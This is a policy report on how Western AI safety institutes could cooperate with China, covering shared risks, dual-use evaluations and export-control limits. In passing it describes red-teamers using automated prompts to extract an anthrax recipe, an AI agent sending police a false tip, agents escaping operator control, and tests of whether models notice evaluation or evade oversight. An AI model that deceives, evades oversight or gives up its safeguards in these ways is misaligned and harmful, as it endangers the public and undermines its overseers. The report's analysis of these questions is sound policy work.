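# Working with China on AI safety: what limits Western institutes, and how the UK and US differ

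## Who would cooperate with whom, and on what?

Cooperation with China on AI safety means any contact through which Western and Chinese governments, laboratories or researchers try to reduce the dangers of advanced AI together. It could range from meetings of diplomats to an agreement, with inspections, that limits how powerful a system either country may build. No such agreement exists yet. The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, and China has a network of institutions with overlapping aims. Law, security policy and domestic politics restrict what the Western bodies can do with Chinese counterparts, and the restrictions differ between the UK and the US. In 2026 the US agreed on an AI dialogue with China at the level of presidents, while Britain's known AI dialogue with China runs between officials, even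 though Britain has a reputation as the more open of the two.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies how the newest AI models could cause serious harm. It concentrates on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. It mainly uses evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

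One evaluation at the British institute tests whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack on a company's computer network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A government can use such a result to estimate how much time and skill the model would save an attacker, which researchers call uplift.

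The institute also tests safeguards. When a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, the institute's red team (staff who play the attacker) sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe. The team reports such findings to the developer, which then tries to fix the weakness.

Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, because the developer has published its trained parameters. The American centre has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, without needing Chinese cooperation. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can give testers access.

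### The British institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was first part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the government divided that department's functions among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and the cabinet, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its stated mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced ...".

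UK AISI has no legal power over AI companies, and the companies do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models. The institute publishes some of its research and shares much of the rest only with certain government agencies and companies.

The institute changed its name on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, spoke at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, narrowed the institute's stated mission. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and closer ties to the Ministry of Defence's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

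Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both remarks fit the new mission, since testing AI for weapons and hacking risks remained central to it. The announcement does not mention China, but the closer ties to defence and intelligence probably matter more for dealings with China than the word "security" in the institute's name, because they give it more to protect.

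### The American centre

The United States also founded an AI Safety Institute in late 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the safety institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security".

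The U.S. Department of Commerce kept testing among CAISI's tasks after the change, telling it to evaluate models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The other tasks concern competition. CAISI is to assess the capabilities of "adversary AI systems", search them for backdoors, resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". It is also to work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the Commerce Department's export controls. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) named China explicitly and listed tracking US-China competition on AI among the centre's focus areas.

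Like UK AISI, CAISI is not a regulator. Developers submit their models under voluntary agreements, often before release and with some safeguards removed. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" (the full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). In American official papers since then, "super intelligence" means AI in general, not a machine that outperforms all humans. The centre's name changed for a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its task list, on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super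 Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the 2025 list with the new term put in. CAISI remains the handier name for the body in both periods.

The centre's independence has become less certain. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The AP also reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing is more accurate for the centre's reports on the safety of particular systems, which Congress began asking about in August, than for its guidance. On 24 November the centre requested public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring uplift.

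### The Chinese counterpart

China's official counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of several institutions. A foreign partner therefore deals with a group of organisations with their own histories rather than a single agency like UK AISI or CAISI. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, already lists most of these institutions.

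### Three tracks of talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outside experts, and the officials usually attend without committing their governments to anything. Track 2 talks involve only non-officials, such as professors, company scientists and retired diplomats.

The US-China dialogue of 2026 is Track 1. China's commerce ministry announced a first exchange on AI within the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, the two governments agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The International Dialogues on AI Safety, an example of Track 2, is a series of meetings that brings together AI experts, mainly from China and Western countries,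 who have issued joint statements calling for cooperation against severe AI risks.

In AI, the tracks are hard to tell apart. Researchers at UK AISI are government employees, so a scholarly meeting that one of them attends is arguably Track 1.5. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is closely involved in the International Dialogues, is government-backed, so its scientists may have access to officials even if they hold no office themselves.

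### Five levels of cooperation

The tracks describe who takes part. They don't measure how much the two sides exchange, and no official scale does. The working order below is based on how much each side has to reveal or give up. The examples are hypothetical but plausible.

| Level | What passes between the sides | Plausible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Meetings | Views and concerns | British and Chinese officials compare the AI risks that worry them most |
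| 2. Exchange of publishable findings | Methods and results that either side could put on its website | CAISI and a CnAISDA member swap guidance on testing models before release |
| 3. Joint research | Shared work, and the know-how that comes with it | Scientists from UK AISI and the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab design a test of whether models notice that they are under evaluation |
| 4. Exchange of unpublished tests, incident reports or model access | Information that each side would otherwise keep to itself | Washington tells Beijing that an AI agent has escaped its operator's control, and which systems it may reach |
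| 5. Verified limits on development | A restriction, and the means to check it | The United States and China both suspend training of a certain class of model and admit inspectors to data centres |

Cooperation on a high track can be at a low level. Two presidents who meet only to exchange views are at level 1, while two doctoral students who write a paper together are at level 3.

Publication alone is not cooperation, even though anyone in Beijing can read NIST's draft on uplift. Level 2 begins when the two sides exchange or discuss findings. Joint research ranks higher, even if every result is published, because people who work together also learn things that nobody writes down. An incident channel is an agreed line through which one government warns another of a serious AI-related event. Setting one up is an outcome of a meeting, and the channel reaches level 4 only when a government uses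 it to send a report. Promises that neither side can check do not count as level 5, however strict their wording.

A single plan can span several levels. Before the November 2026 summit, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue should be used to share best practices for testing advanced models and to set up a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Those aims belong to levels 2 and 4.

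### The risks that both sides name

The most concrete shared concern is misuse by non-state actors. Criminals or terrorists might use a model to plan a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. The British and American institutes' mandates both cover these dangers. In China, TC260, a committee of the national standards body, has issued a voluntary risk framework that also covers cybersecurity and lowered barriers to biological and chemical weapons.

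TC260's framework also includes loss of human control over advanced AI. The concern has become more practical with the spread of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Associated Press reported a recent case in which an agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Under a definition that three US agencies adopted in October 2026, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set (*When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, The National Law Review, 2026). The agencies separate loss of control from misuse by treating an agent's actions as instructed if an outsider has hijacked it with hidden instructions.

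The third concern is accidental escalation, in which an AI system in military use starts or worsens a conflict that neither government wanted. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports his words alongside the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi speaks more broadly of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. The two accounts overlap, but the specific military pledge comes from the American one.

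The two sides agree on these dangers, but not on everything that either calls safety. Chinese testing bodies also check a model's output for "public order and morality" and for compliance with political controls on content. UK AISI has no such task, and since 2025 its remit has excluded questions of freedom of speech.

### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the Bletchley Park summit, which China attends, and announces its AI Safety Institute.
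- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva for talks on AI.
- **November 2024:** Presidents Biden and Xi affirm that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- **February 2025:** CnAISDA makes its public debut, and Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- **May 2025:** British and Chinese officials hold a dialogue on AI.
- **June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
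- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi agree in Washington on an AI dialogue and an incident channel.
- **November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet again in Shenzhen and discuss human control of AI.

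## Which kinds of safety knowledge can rivals share without helping each other do harm?

Much of the research that makes AI safer is dual-use, because it also makes AI more useful, including for harm. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like those rated highly. This makes harmful answers rarer, but it also makes the model better at doing what its user wants. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that explaining such a technique to a rival would lower the risk of an accident with the rival's systems but also help the rival build more useful ones, including military ones.

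Safety research sometimes makes models more capable without anyone planning it. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, seems to have helped developers build models that can take in longer texts. Testing can have the same effect, because evaluators look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. One early method was to tell the model to "think step by step". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that this improved results on many tasks, and that developers have since written it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

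Talks can also reveal how capable a country's AI already is. Explaining which research areas a company is investing in, for example, gives away something about what the company can do. Guest and Williams describe several ways a rival could use such information. If it learned that a country's AI was very good at defending computer networks, it could plan another kind of attack. If it learned that the AI systems running critical infrastructure were fragile, it would know where to strike. A rival that is more certain of its opponent's strength may also act more boldly.

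Governments sometimes reveal their strength on purpose, for example to make an arms control agreement possible. It is also unclear whether openness makes a race to build AI more dangerous. In one formal model that Guest and Williams cite, openness increases the danger, but in a more recent one it does so only where a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. They consider national security a stronger reason for caution than the fear of speeding up a race.

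### Grading the research areas

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four risks in joint safety research:

- **Advancing the global frontier.** The work makes the most capable AI systems more capable still, which a state may not want if it hoped to be the only one to benefit.
- **Helping the rival catch up.** The weaker side gains more from the work than the leader does.
- **Exposing other national secrets.** To estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's infrastructure, researchers need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
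- **Giving a hostile partner an opening.** The partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse shared resources.

They then grade four research areas against these risks.

| Research area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a hostile partner an opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
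| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues graded the risks by judgment rather than measurement, and no grade is higher than moderate. They did not estimate how much good cooperation in each area would do, so a low-risk area isn't necessarily the best choice.

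**Protocols** are written procedures and best practices. They include common definitions of an AI incident and the safety frameworks in which companies set out what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Protocols are the safest kind of knowledge to share because they mostly contain what both sides already know. That also limits what either side can learn from them, but a common definition could still matter a great deal, because a channel for reporting incidents works badly if Washington and Beijing disagree about which events call for a warning. The main danger is political, since states and companies use standard-setting to favour their own interests.

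**Verification** means checking a specific claim, for example that a developer used no more than a stated amount of computing power to train a model. It reveals less than an open-ended investigation. An inspector checking whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset needs only a yes or no, not the full list that an open-ended question about training data would require. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much the cameras could see.

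Working with a rival on verification is slightly riskier than working on protocols because verification involves hardware. Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre may also see how its owner protects it. A rival that helps design a checking device could build in a hidden flaw and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws. Verified limits on development, the highest level of cooperation, would depend on verification research.

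**Infrastructure** covers the tools and computers that safety researchers use, so its grades combine very different things. Sharing Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, probably exposes no national secrets. Sharing a computing cluster is riskier, because a partner could use the chips to develop a harmful system or tamper with the equipment, but it would also make it easier for each side to notice what the other was doing with the cluster.

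**Evaluations** are the main work of UK AISI and CAISI, and the risk of sharing them depends heavily on the subject. Testing whether a model produces false or biased statements requires no secrets, but testing whether it can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon requires specialist knowledge that governments protect. A good test also gives anyone who wants a dangerous capability a way to measure progress towards it. Guest and Williams still include tests for skills that would help a model evade human oversight among their lower-risk topics, although these are dangerous-capability tests too. They require no expertise in weapons, and neither government wants to lose control of its own systems.

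The Western institutes therefore have most to offer on evaluations, which need more care to share than protocols or verification do. The care needed depends on which part of an evaluation they share.

### An example: do the models refuse dangerous biology questions?

Suppose a Western institute and a Chinese one want to check that their countries' models refuse to help someone make a biological weapon. The risks at each step follow largely from those Bucknall and colleagues describe.

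The institutes could start by exchanging only their method: how many questions they ask, how often they repeat each one, who judges the answers and what counts as a refusal. A hostile reader would gain very little from this, except from any technique for breaking the model's safeguards. UK AISI's red team needed automated attacks to get its anthrax recipe, so a serious test has to include them. If the method came with prompts that work, a hostile reader could use them on the same model. The institutes can tell each other that they use automated attacks, and how long they run them, without sharing the prompts.

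Next they might exchange a few sample questions, which would show how specific the test is and roughly where each institute draws the line between ordinary and dangerous biology. A hostile reader would get a hint of what worries specialists, but the institutes could limit this by choosing topics found in any textbook. An honest partner would gain more, because it could see whether the two sides agree on what makes a question dangerous.

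The full test set is far more sensitive. If experts have written several hundred questions about the hardest steps in making a weapon, an attacker could learn from the list what to research, even without answers. A developer could also train its model to refuse exactly those questions, so that the model would pass the test but still answer similar ones. A developer that wanted a model good at weapons biology could remove the safeguards and use the questions to track its progress. An answer key would make all of these risks worse. A test of what the model knows needs one, but a simple refusal test doesn't, because the judges only have to see whether the model declined.

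That difference matters especially for China. Almost all Chinese models are open-source, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. Users can download such a model and modify it without the developer's knowledge, which makes it hard to keep the original safeguards in place. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. The institutes would also need the more sensitive kind of test to find out how much dangerous biological information users could get from the model once the safeguards are gone.

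Whether results are safer to share than questions depends on how detailed the results are. A rival can learn roughly how good a model's safeguards are from an overall figure, such as 97 refusals out of 100. An attacker who had the questions and the result for each one would know which model to use and what to ask it. Those results are much less useful to an attacker if the developer fixes the weakness before the institute shares them. Sharing results for an open-weight model gives away very little, because the other institute could run the test itself.

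Model access reveals the most, but how much depends on the type of access. An ordinary account shows the other side only what any customer can see. A version without safeguards, which American developers sometimes give CAISI, would let a hostile tester get dangerous answers directly. The tester could also train another model on the outputs, a technique called distillation, which can transfer capability without access to the original's parameters. Bucknall and colleagues think such misuse is unlikely to go completely undetected, but the tester would still have any answers obtained before detection.

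American developers and officials already restrict access to the most sensitive models. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked to use the model. By July the US government was restricting a later version, Mythos 5, to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to exchange testing protocols, red-teaming techniques and ways of reducing risk, but not to discuss access to American models.

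Part of the problem may have a technical solution. One institute could run its questions against the other country's model inside a sealed computing environment that releases only the score. Early experiments suggest that such environments can keep the test data private, according to Bucknall and colleagues. But both sides would have to trust the environment, so they would first need a way to verify it. More simply, each institute could test its own country's models with its own questions and exchange only the totals, but neither could then check the other's figures.

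On this report's scale of cooperation, sharing a test's method and a few harmless sample questions is level 2, the exchange of publishable findings. Sharing the full test set, unpublished results or access to an unreleased model is level 4. Two institutes could share only the level 2 material and still learn how to improve their own tests.

### Where Chinese and American documents agree

Even a harmless exchange is of little use if the two sides are worried about different things. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, proposed laws, regulations, standards, company white papers and technical reports on models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own public.

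They read the documents in the original languages, marked 430 passages, and assigned each to a type of risk or a type of governance. Two authors then independently judged how far the two countries agreed on each type, and resolved their own disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, and "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences. The table gives the main results.

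| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested parties together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; lack of robustness; models that nobody can explain | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; controls on data and computing power; pilot schemes |

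The strongest agreement is thus on ordinary product safety. Agreement is only moderate on the catastrophic risks that matter most to the institutes, and the case of chemical and biological weapons shows why. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked how much AI would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet, and weighed that against AI's value for defence. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, also tested models for hazardous chemicals, but it treated them as forbidden content, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography.

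The two approaches lead to different tests. A content test checks whether the model produces a forbidden text, while an uplift test measures how much the model helps an attacker. If one institute passed a model on the content test and the other passed it on the uplift test, their results would not be comparable.

The comparison is also dated, because Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which has since been rescinded. Bias probably matters less in Washington now, because CAISI's instructions focus on cyberattacks and weapons. The two sides may have moved closer together on weapons. TC260, the Chinese standards committee, mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 standard and removed the reference from a later draft, but its voluntary risk framework now covers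 both.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss which dangerous capabilities to test for, which results should count as red lines, and how to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. They would leave reliability and robustness to standards bodies, and newer ideas, such as using AI to test AI, to Track 2 meetings. Their proposal for governments need not conflict with the caution of Bucknall and colleagues about evaluations, because officials can agree that every frontier model should face a test for biological weapons, and even on what result should stop its release, without showing each other the test questions. Saad Siddiqui is a lead contributor to both papers, so they aren't fully independent.

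### What the nuclear precedent shows

Supporters of cooperation often point to the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Americans did this because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered them too. They explained how the locks worked in principle but withheld sensitive information about the weapons themselves.

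Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and a co-author of the document comparison, analysed such transfers in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Drawing on his work, Bucknall and colleagues say this one was possible because both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets. The second condition limits the precedent even in nuclear matters, since engineers can hardly explain a complicated lock built deep into a weapon without also explaining part of the weapon.

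Some AI safety knowledge meets both conditions. A definition of an incident is simple, and so is a procedure for shutting down an AI agent that has escaped its operator's control. Guest and Williams suggest anomaly detection among technical methods, because it spots hazardous behaviour in a system but adds little to what the system can do. A government could publish such methods without asking for anything in return, much as the US did with the basic design of the locks.

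The comparison with nuclear locks fails for RLHF. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but RLHF makes a model more useful, and explaining it means explaining part of how developers train good models. The American government also controlled the nuclear technology it described, whereas private companies own the frontier models, and UK AISI doesn't know how the companies train them. AI changes quickly too, so officials may be wrong about which techniques will remain harmless. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" began as a few words in a prompt and later became part of commercial products.

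American nuclear cooperation with China is a closer precedent in some ways, but the partners were very unequal when it began, soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. It ranged from basic research to power generation and the protection of civilian nuclear material. Siegfried Hecker writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China had started late in all these fields and wanted to learn, while the United States was far ahead. In AI, China is a serious competitor, so the United States has more to lose from a small leak than it did then, and also more to learn from China.

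Governments may stop talking even when the knowledge they would share is harmless. The US and China opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016, but their rivalry has since derailed official work there and elsewhere in the field, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit (NTI, 2026). Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial, or Track 2, dialogue. If politics can stop official cooperation on guarding nuclear material, it can also stop an exchange about testing chatbots, however little the exchange would reveal.

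### Can harmless meetings help spies?

A sceptic can object that the topic of a meeting hardly matters, because the meeting itself is useful to an intelligence service. It introduces Chinese officials or agents to Western specialists who know much more than they say in the room. A friendly contact may later lead to a request for an unpublished draft, or to a targeted email designed to steal a password. Guest and Williams acknowledge that taking part in a dialogue could make people more vulnerable to espionage, but they leave the problem out of their analysis and call for others to study how serious it is.

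The best reply is that such contacts are already common. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. An intelligence service that wants to meet Western AI scientists can send someone to a conference, so a few more meetings a year probably add little. Organisers of a formal dialogue also know who is coming. They can check participants' military links, warn their own side about likely approaches and record what people say.

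Contacts help the Western side too. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly, perhaps with a commitment to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happens. In an emergency, it would help if the recipient of a warning already knew the sender.

The reply works better for university professors than for staff of UK AISI or CAISI. Most of what a professor knows will eventually be published. An institute's testers may have used unreleased models with some safeguards removed, and they know which attacks worked, but they are also best able to discuss testing methods. An institute can reduce the risk by sending staff who design tests but have no access to unreleased models, though the conversation will be less expert.

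## What stops US institutes and researchers from working with China?

American law lets AI researchers meet Chinese colleagues, read their papers and discuss published work with them. It is much stricter when the knowledge is unpublished or classified, or when the Chinese partner is on a government blacklist. Much AI safety research falls outside those restrictions, so the law alone can't explain why American officials hesitate to work with China. Politics explains much of their hesitation, as does the number of agencies in Washington with a say over AI.

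### How export rules apply to knowledge

The main rules are the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. Besides goods and software, they cover "technology", meaning information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a particular item. To find out whether they need a licence to pass knowledge to a Chinese partner, American researchers go through four steps:

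1. **Check whether the EAR apply at all.** They don't apply to published information or to the results of most open research.
2. **Check whether the knowledge is on the Commerce Control List.** The list includes know-how for making advanced chips and many dangerous pathogens. Most know-how about training and testing AI models isn't on it. The Biden administration tried to add the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.
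3. **Check whether passing it on counts as an export.** Nothing has to cross a border for this to happen.
4. **Check who will receive it, and for what purpose.** Even knowledge that isn't on the control list needs a licence if it goes to certain organisations or serves certain military purposes.

Many exports of knowledge take place inside the United States. Under the definition in Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a foreigner can receive technology by inspecting equipment or through a spoken or written exchange, in the US or abroad. If a professor in California explains a controlled chip design to a Chinese doctoral student, the law treats the conversation as an export to China, which lawyers call a deemed export.

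The deemed export rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the US or to people with protected status, such as refugees, according to licensing guidelines from the Bureau of Industry and Security. For everyone else, nationality under the rule usually depends on their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. For example, an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain counts as British. In doubtful cases, officials look at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

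US export controls also apply to American technology abroad. If a US developer gives UK AISI unpublished technical data covered by the EAR, the institute may need a US licence to pass it on to China.

Two exemptions keep most academic science out of this system. The first covers published information, including drafts submitted for publication, so researchers can send these to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of an open conference (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). The second covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research, which roughly means open science, and that the researchers intend to publish, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*.

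Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, warns its scientists that they don't qualify for the fundamental research exemption if a sponsor or the government must approve publication, or if they have agreed to limit the team to certain nationalities. The exemption also covers only the results of the research. If a project starts from a company's controlled technology, the team still needs the usual permission to share that technology.

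### From published guidance to private tests

Level 2 cooperation, the exchange of publishable findings, needs no licence. If CAISI and a Chinese institute swap guidance already on their websites, the exemption for published information applies whoever the Chinese partner is. Conversation about the guidance is harder to control, because a Chinese engineer may ask how the Americans got a test to work, and a full answer may include details that nobody means to publish. Staff would need to agree beforehand on what they can say.

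Joint research, at level 3, is often exempt too. Suppose an American university and a Chinese one study whether models notice they are being evaluated, plan to publish all their results, and accept no limits on who may take part. The exemption then covers the results, even while the partners are still discussing a draft. It wouldn't cover a developer's unpublished software that the American team brought to the project, so the Americans would have to check the control list and the recipient before sharing it.

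Reviewing a paper for security can also bring the research under export controls. A government institute might reasonably want to read a joint paper before publication and remove anything that would help an attacker. If the researchers agree to this, their work may lose its exemption as fundamental research.

Material at level 4 is unpublished and the institutes intend to keep it that way, which generally rules out both exemptions. Even so, a table showing how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests is probably not on the control list, so CAISI could probably send it to an unlisted Chinese institute without a licence. The answer key to a test of what a chatbot knows about biological weapons could well need a licence, since it might explain how to produce a pathogen. US controls on hacking tools don't cover information that people share to report a software flaw or respond to a cyber incident,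 so it may be legally easier to send a warning through an incident channel than to exchange attack methods.

Access to models has become harder. Export rules had generally not counted using software over the internet as an export, because the user never receives the software. On 12 June 2026, however, the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it had to restrict foreign nationals' access, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. A Chinese institute would have needed permission from the US government as well as the developer to test such a model.

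CAISI's staff face further restrictions. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's confidential data without authorisation, and other laws punish disclosing classified information. But CAISI and BIS belong to the same department, so an administration that wanted a particular exchange could usually find a way to license it. University researchers have no such influence over the rules they must follow.

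### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations that need special licences to receive American items. On 25 March 2025 the US government added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which takes part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses BAAI and a second organisation of developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes", and of acquiring or trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation.

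Since then, anyone sending BAAI an item subject to the EAR has needed a licence, even for an ordinary laptop that isn't on the control list. Officials review licence applications with a presumption of refusal. The requirement also applies to some products made outside the United States with American technology.

The listing doesn't ban contact with BAAI. It doesn't freeze the academy's money either, as some Treasury sanctions would. For an American researcher, it works roughly as follows:

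| No licence needed | Licence needed |
|---|---|
| Giving a talk at a BAAI conference, based on a published paper | Explaining unpublished technical details of an American company's software to BAAI staff |
| Writing a paper with BAAI scientists, if the research is open and all of it is for publication | Giving BAAI an American server or chip for the project |
| Downloading and testing a model that BAAI has published | Sending BAAI a private set of test questions that the EAR cover |

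Joint research with BAAI is therefore legal but risky. An American scientist rarely needs a licence to tell an unlisted partner about an unpublished method for running a test, because few such methods are on the control list. Telling BAAI without a licence could break the law if the method counts as technology under the EAR and nobody intends to publish it. A cautious university lawyer might advise against the project.

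BAAI criticised the decision and asked BIS to reverse it, calling AI a shared resource for humanity, like electricity (Export Compliance Daily, *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List*, 2025). The committee in charge of the list consists of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. It can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so any single department can block BAAI's removal.

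Outsiders can't easily judge whether BAAI belongs on the list. The official notice gives the accusation but not the evidence, and the government often bases such decisions on classified intelligence. BAAI may do both military work and useful safety work. If so, the listing targets a real danger but also makes it harder to work with one of the Chinese institutes that matter most to safety researchers.

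The Zhipu group, which now trades as Z.ai, is another listed organisation that matters for AI safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security added several of its companies to the Entity List in January 2025. CAISI could still assess Z.ai's GLM-5.2, because downloading a published Chinese model sends nothing to China. Discussing unpublished test results with Z.ai's engineers would be legally riskier, although they are best placed to fix any weakness.

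### A science agreement that leaves AI out

President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the first US-China science and technology agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. It was one of the first major agreements between the two governments, and it isn't a treaty requiring Senate approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). Such agreements give government scientists a common framework for joint projects.

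The US and China renewed their science and technology agreement for five years on 13 December 2024, but only for basic research. The agreement explicitly excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies, according to McKenzie (2024), a science policy reporter at the American Institute of Physics. The US government counts AI among those technologies. A State Department official who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gave earthquake sensor data as an example of what the agreement is for.

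CAISI could argue that the exclusion's wording doesn't cover safety tests, because testing whether a model refuses to explain how to make anthrax is hardly the same as developing AI. But safety research can improve a model's capabilities too. US agencies must also clear technology projects within the government before starting them, and an official who opposed an AI project could probably stop it at that stage.

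The agreement also covers fewer people than it used to. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a legal commentary, criticises it for covering only cooperation between governments, because private participants are often more vulnerable in politically difficult times. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* notes that the earlier agreement also encouraged universities and laboratories to work together. China IPR calls the new version "a narrow and weak bridge" but still considers it better than no framework.

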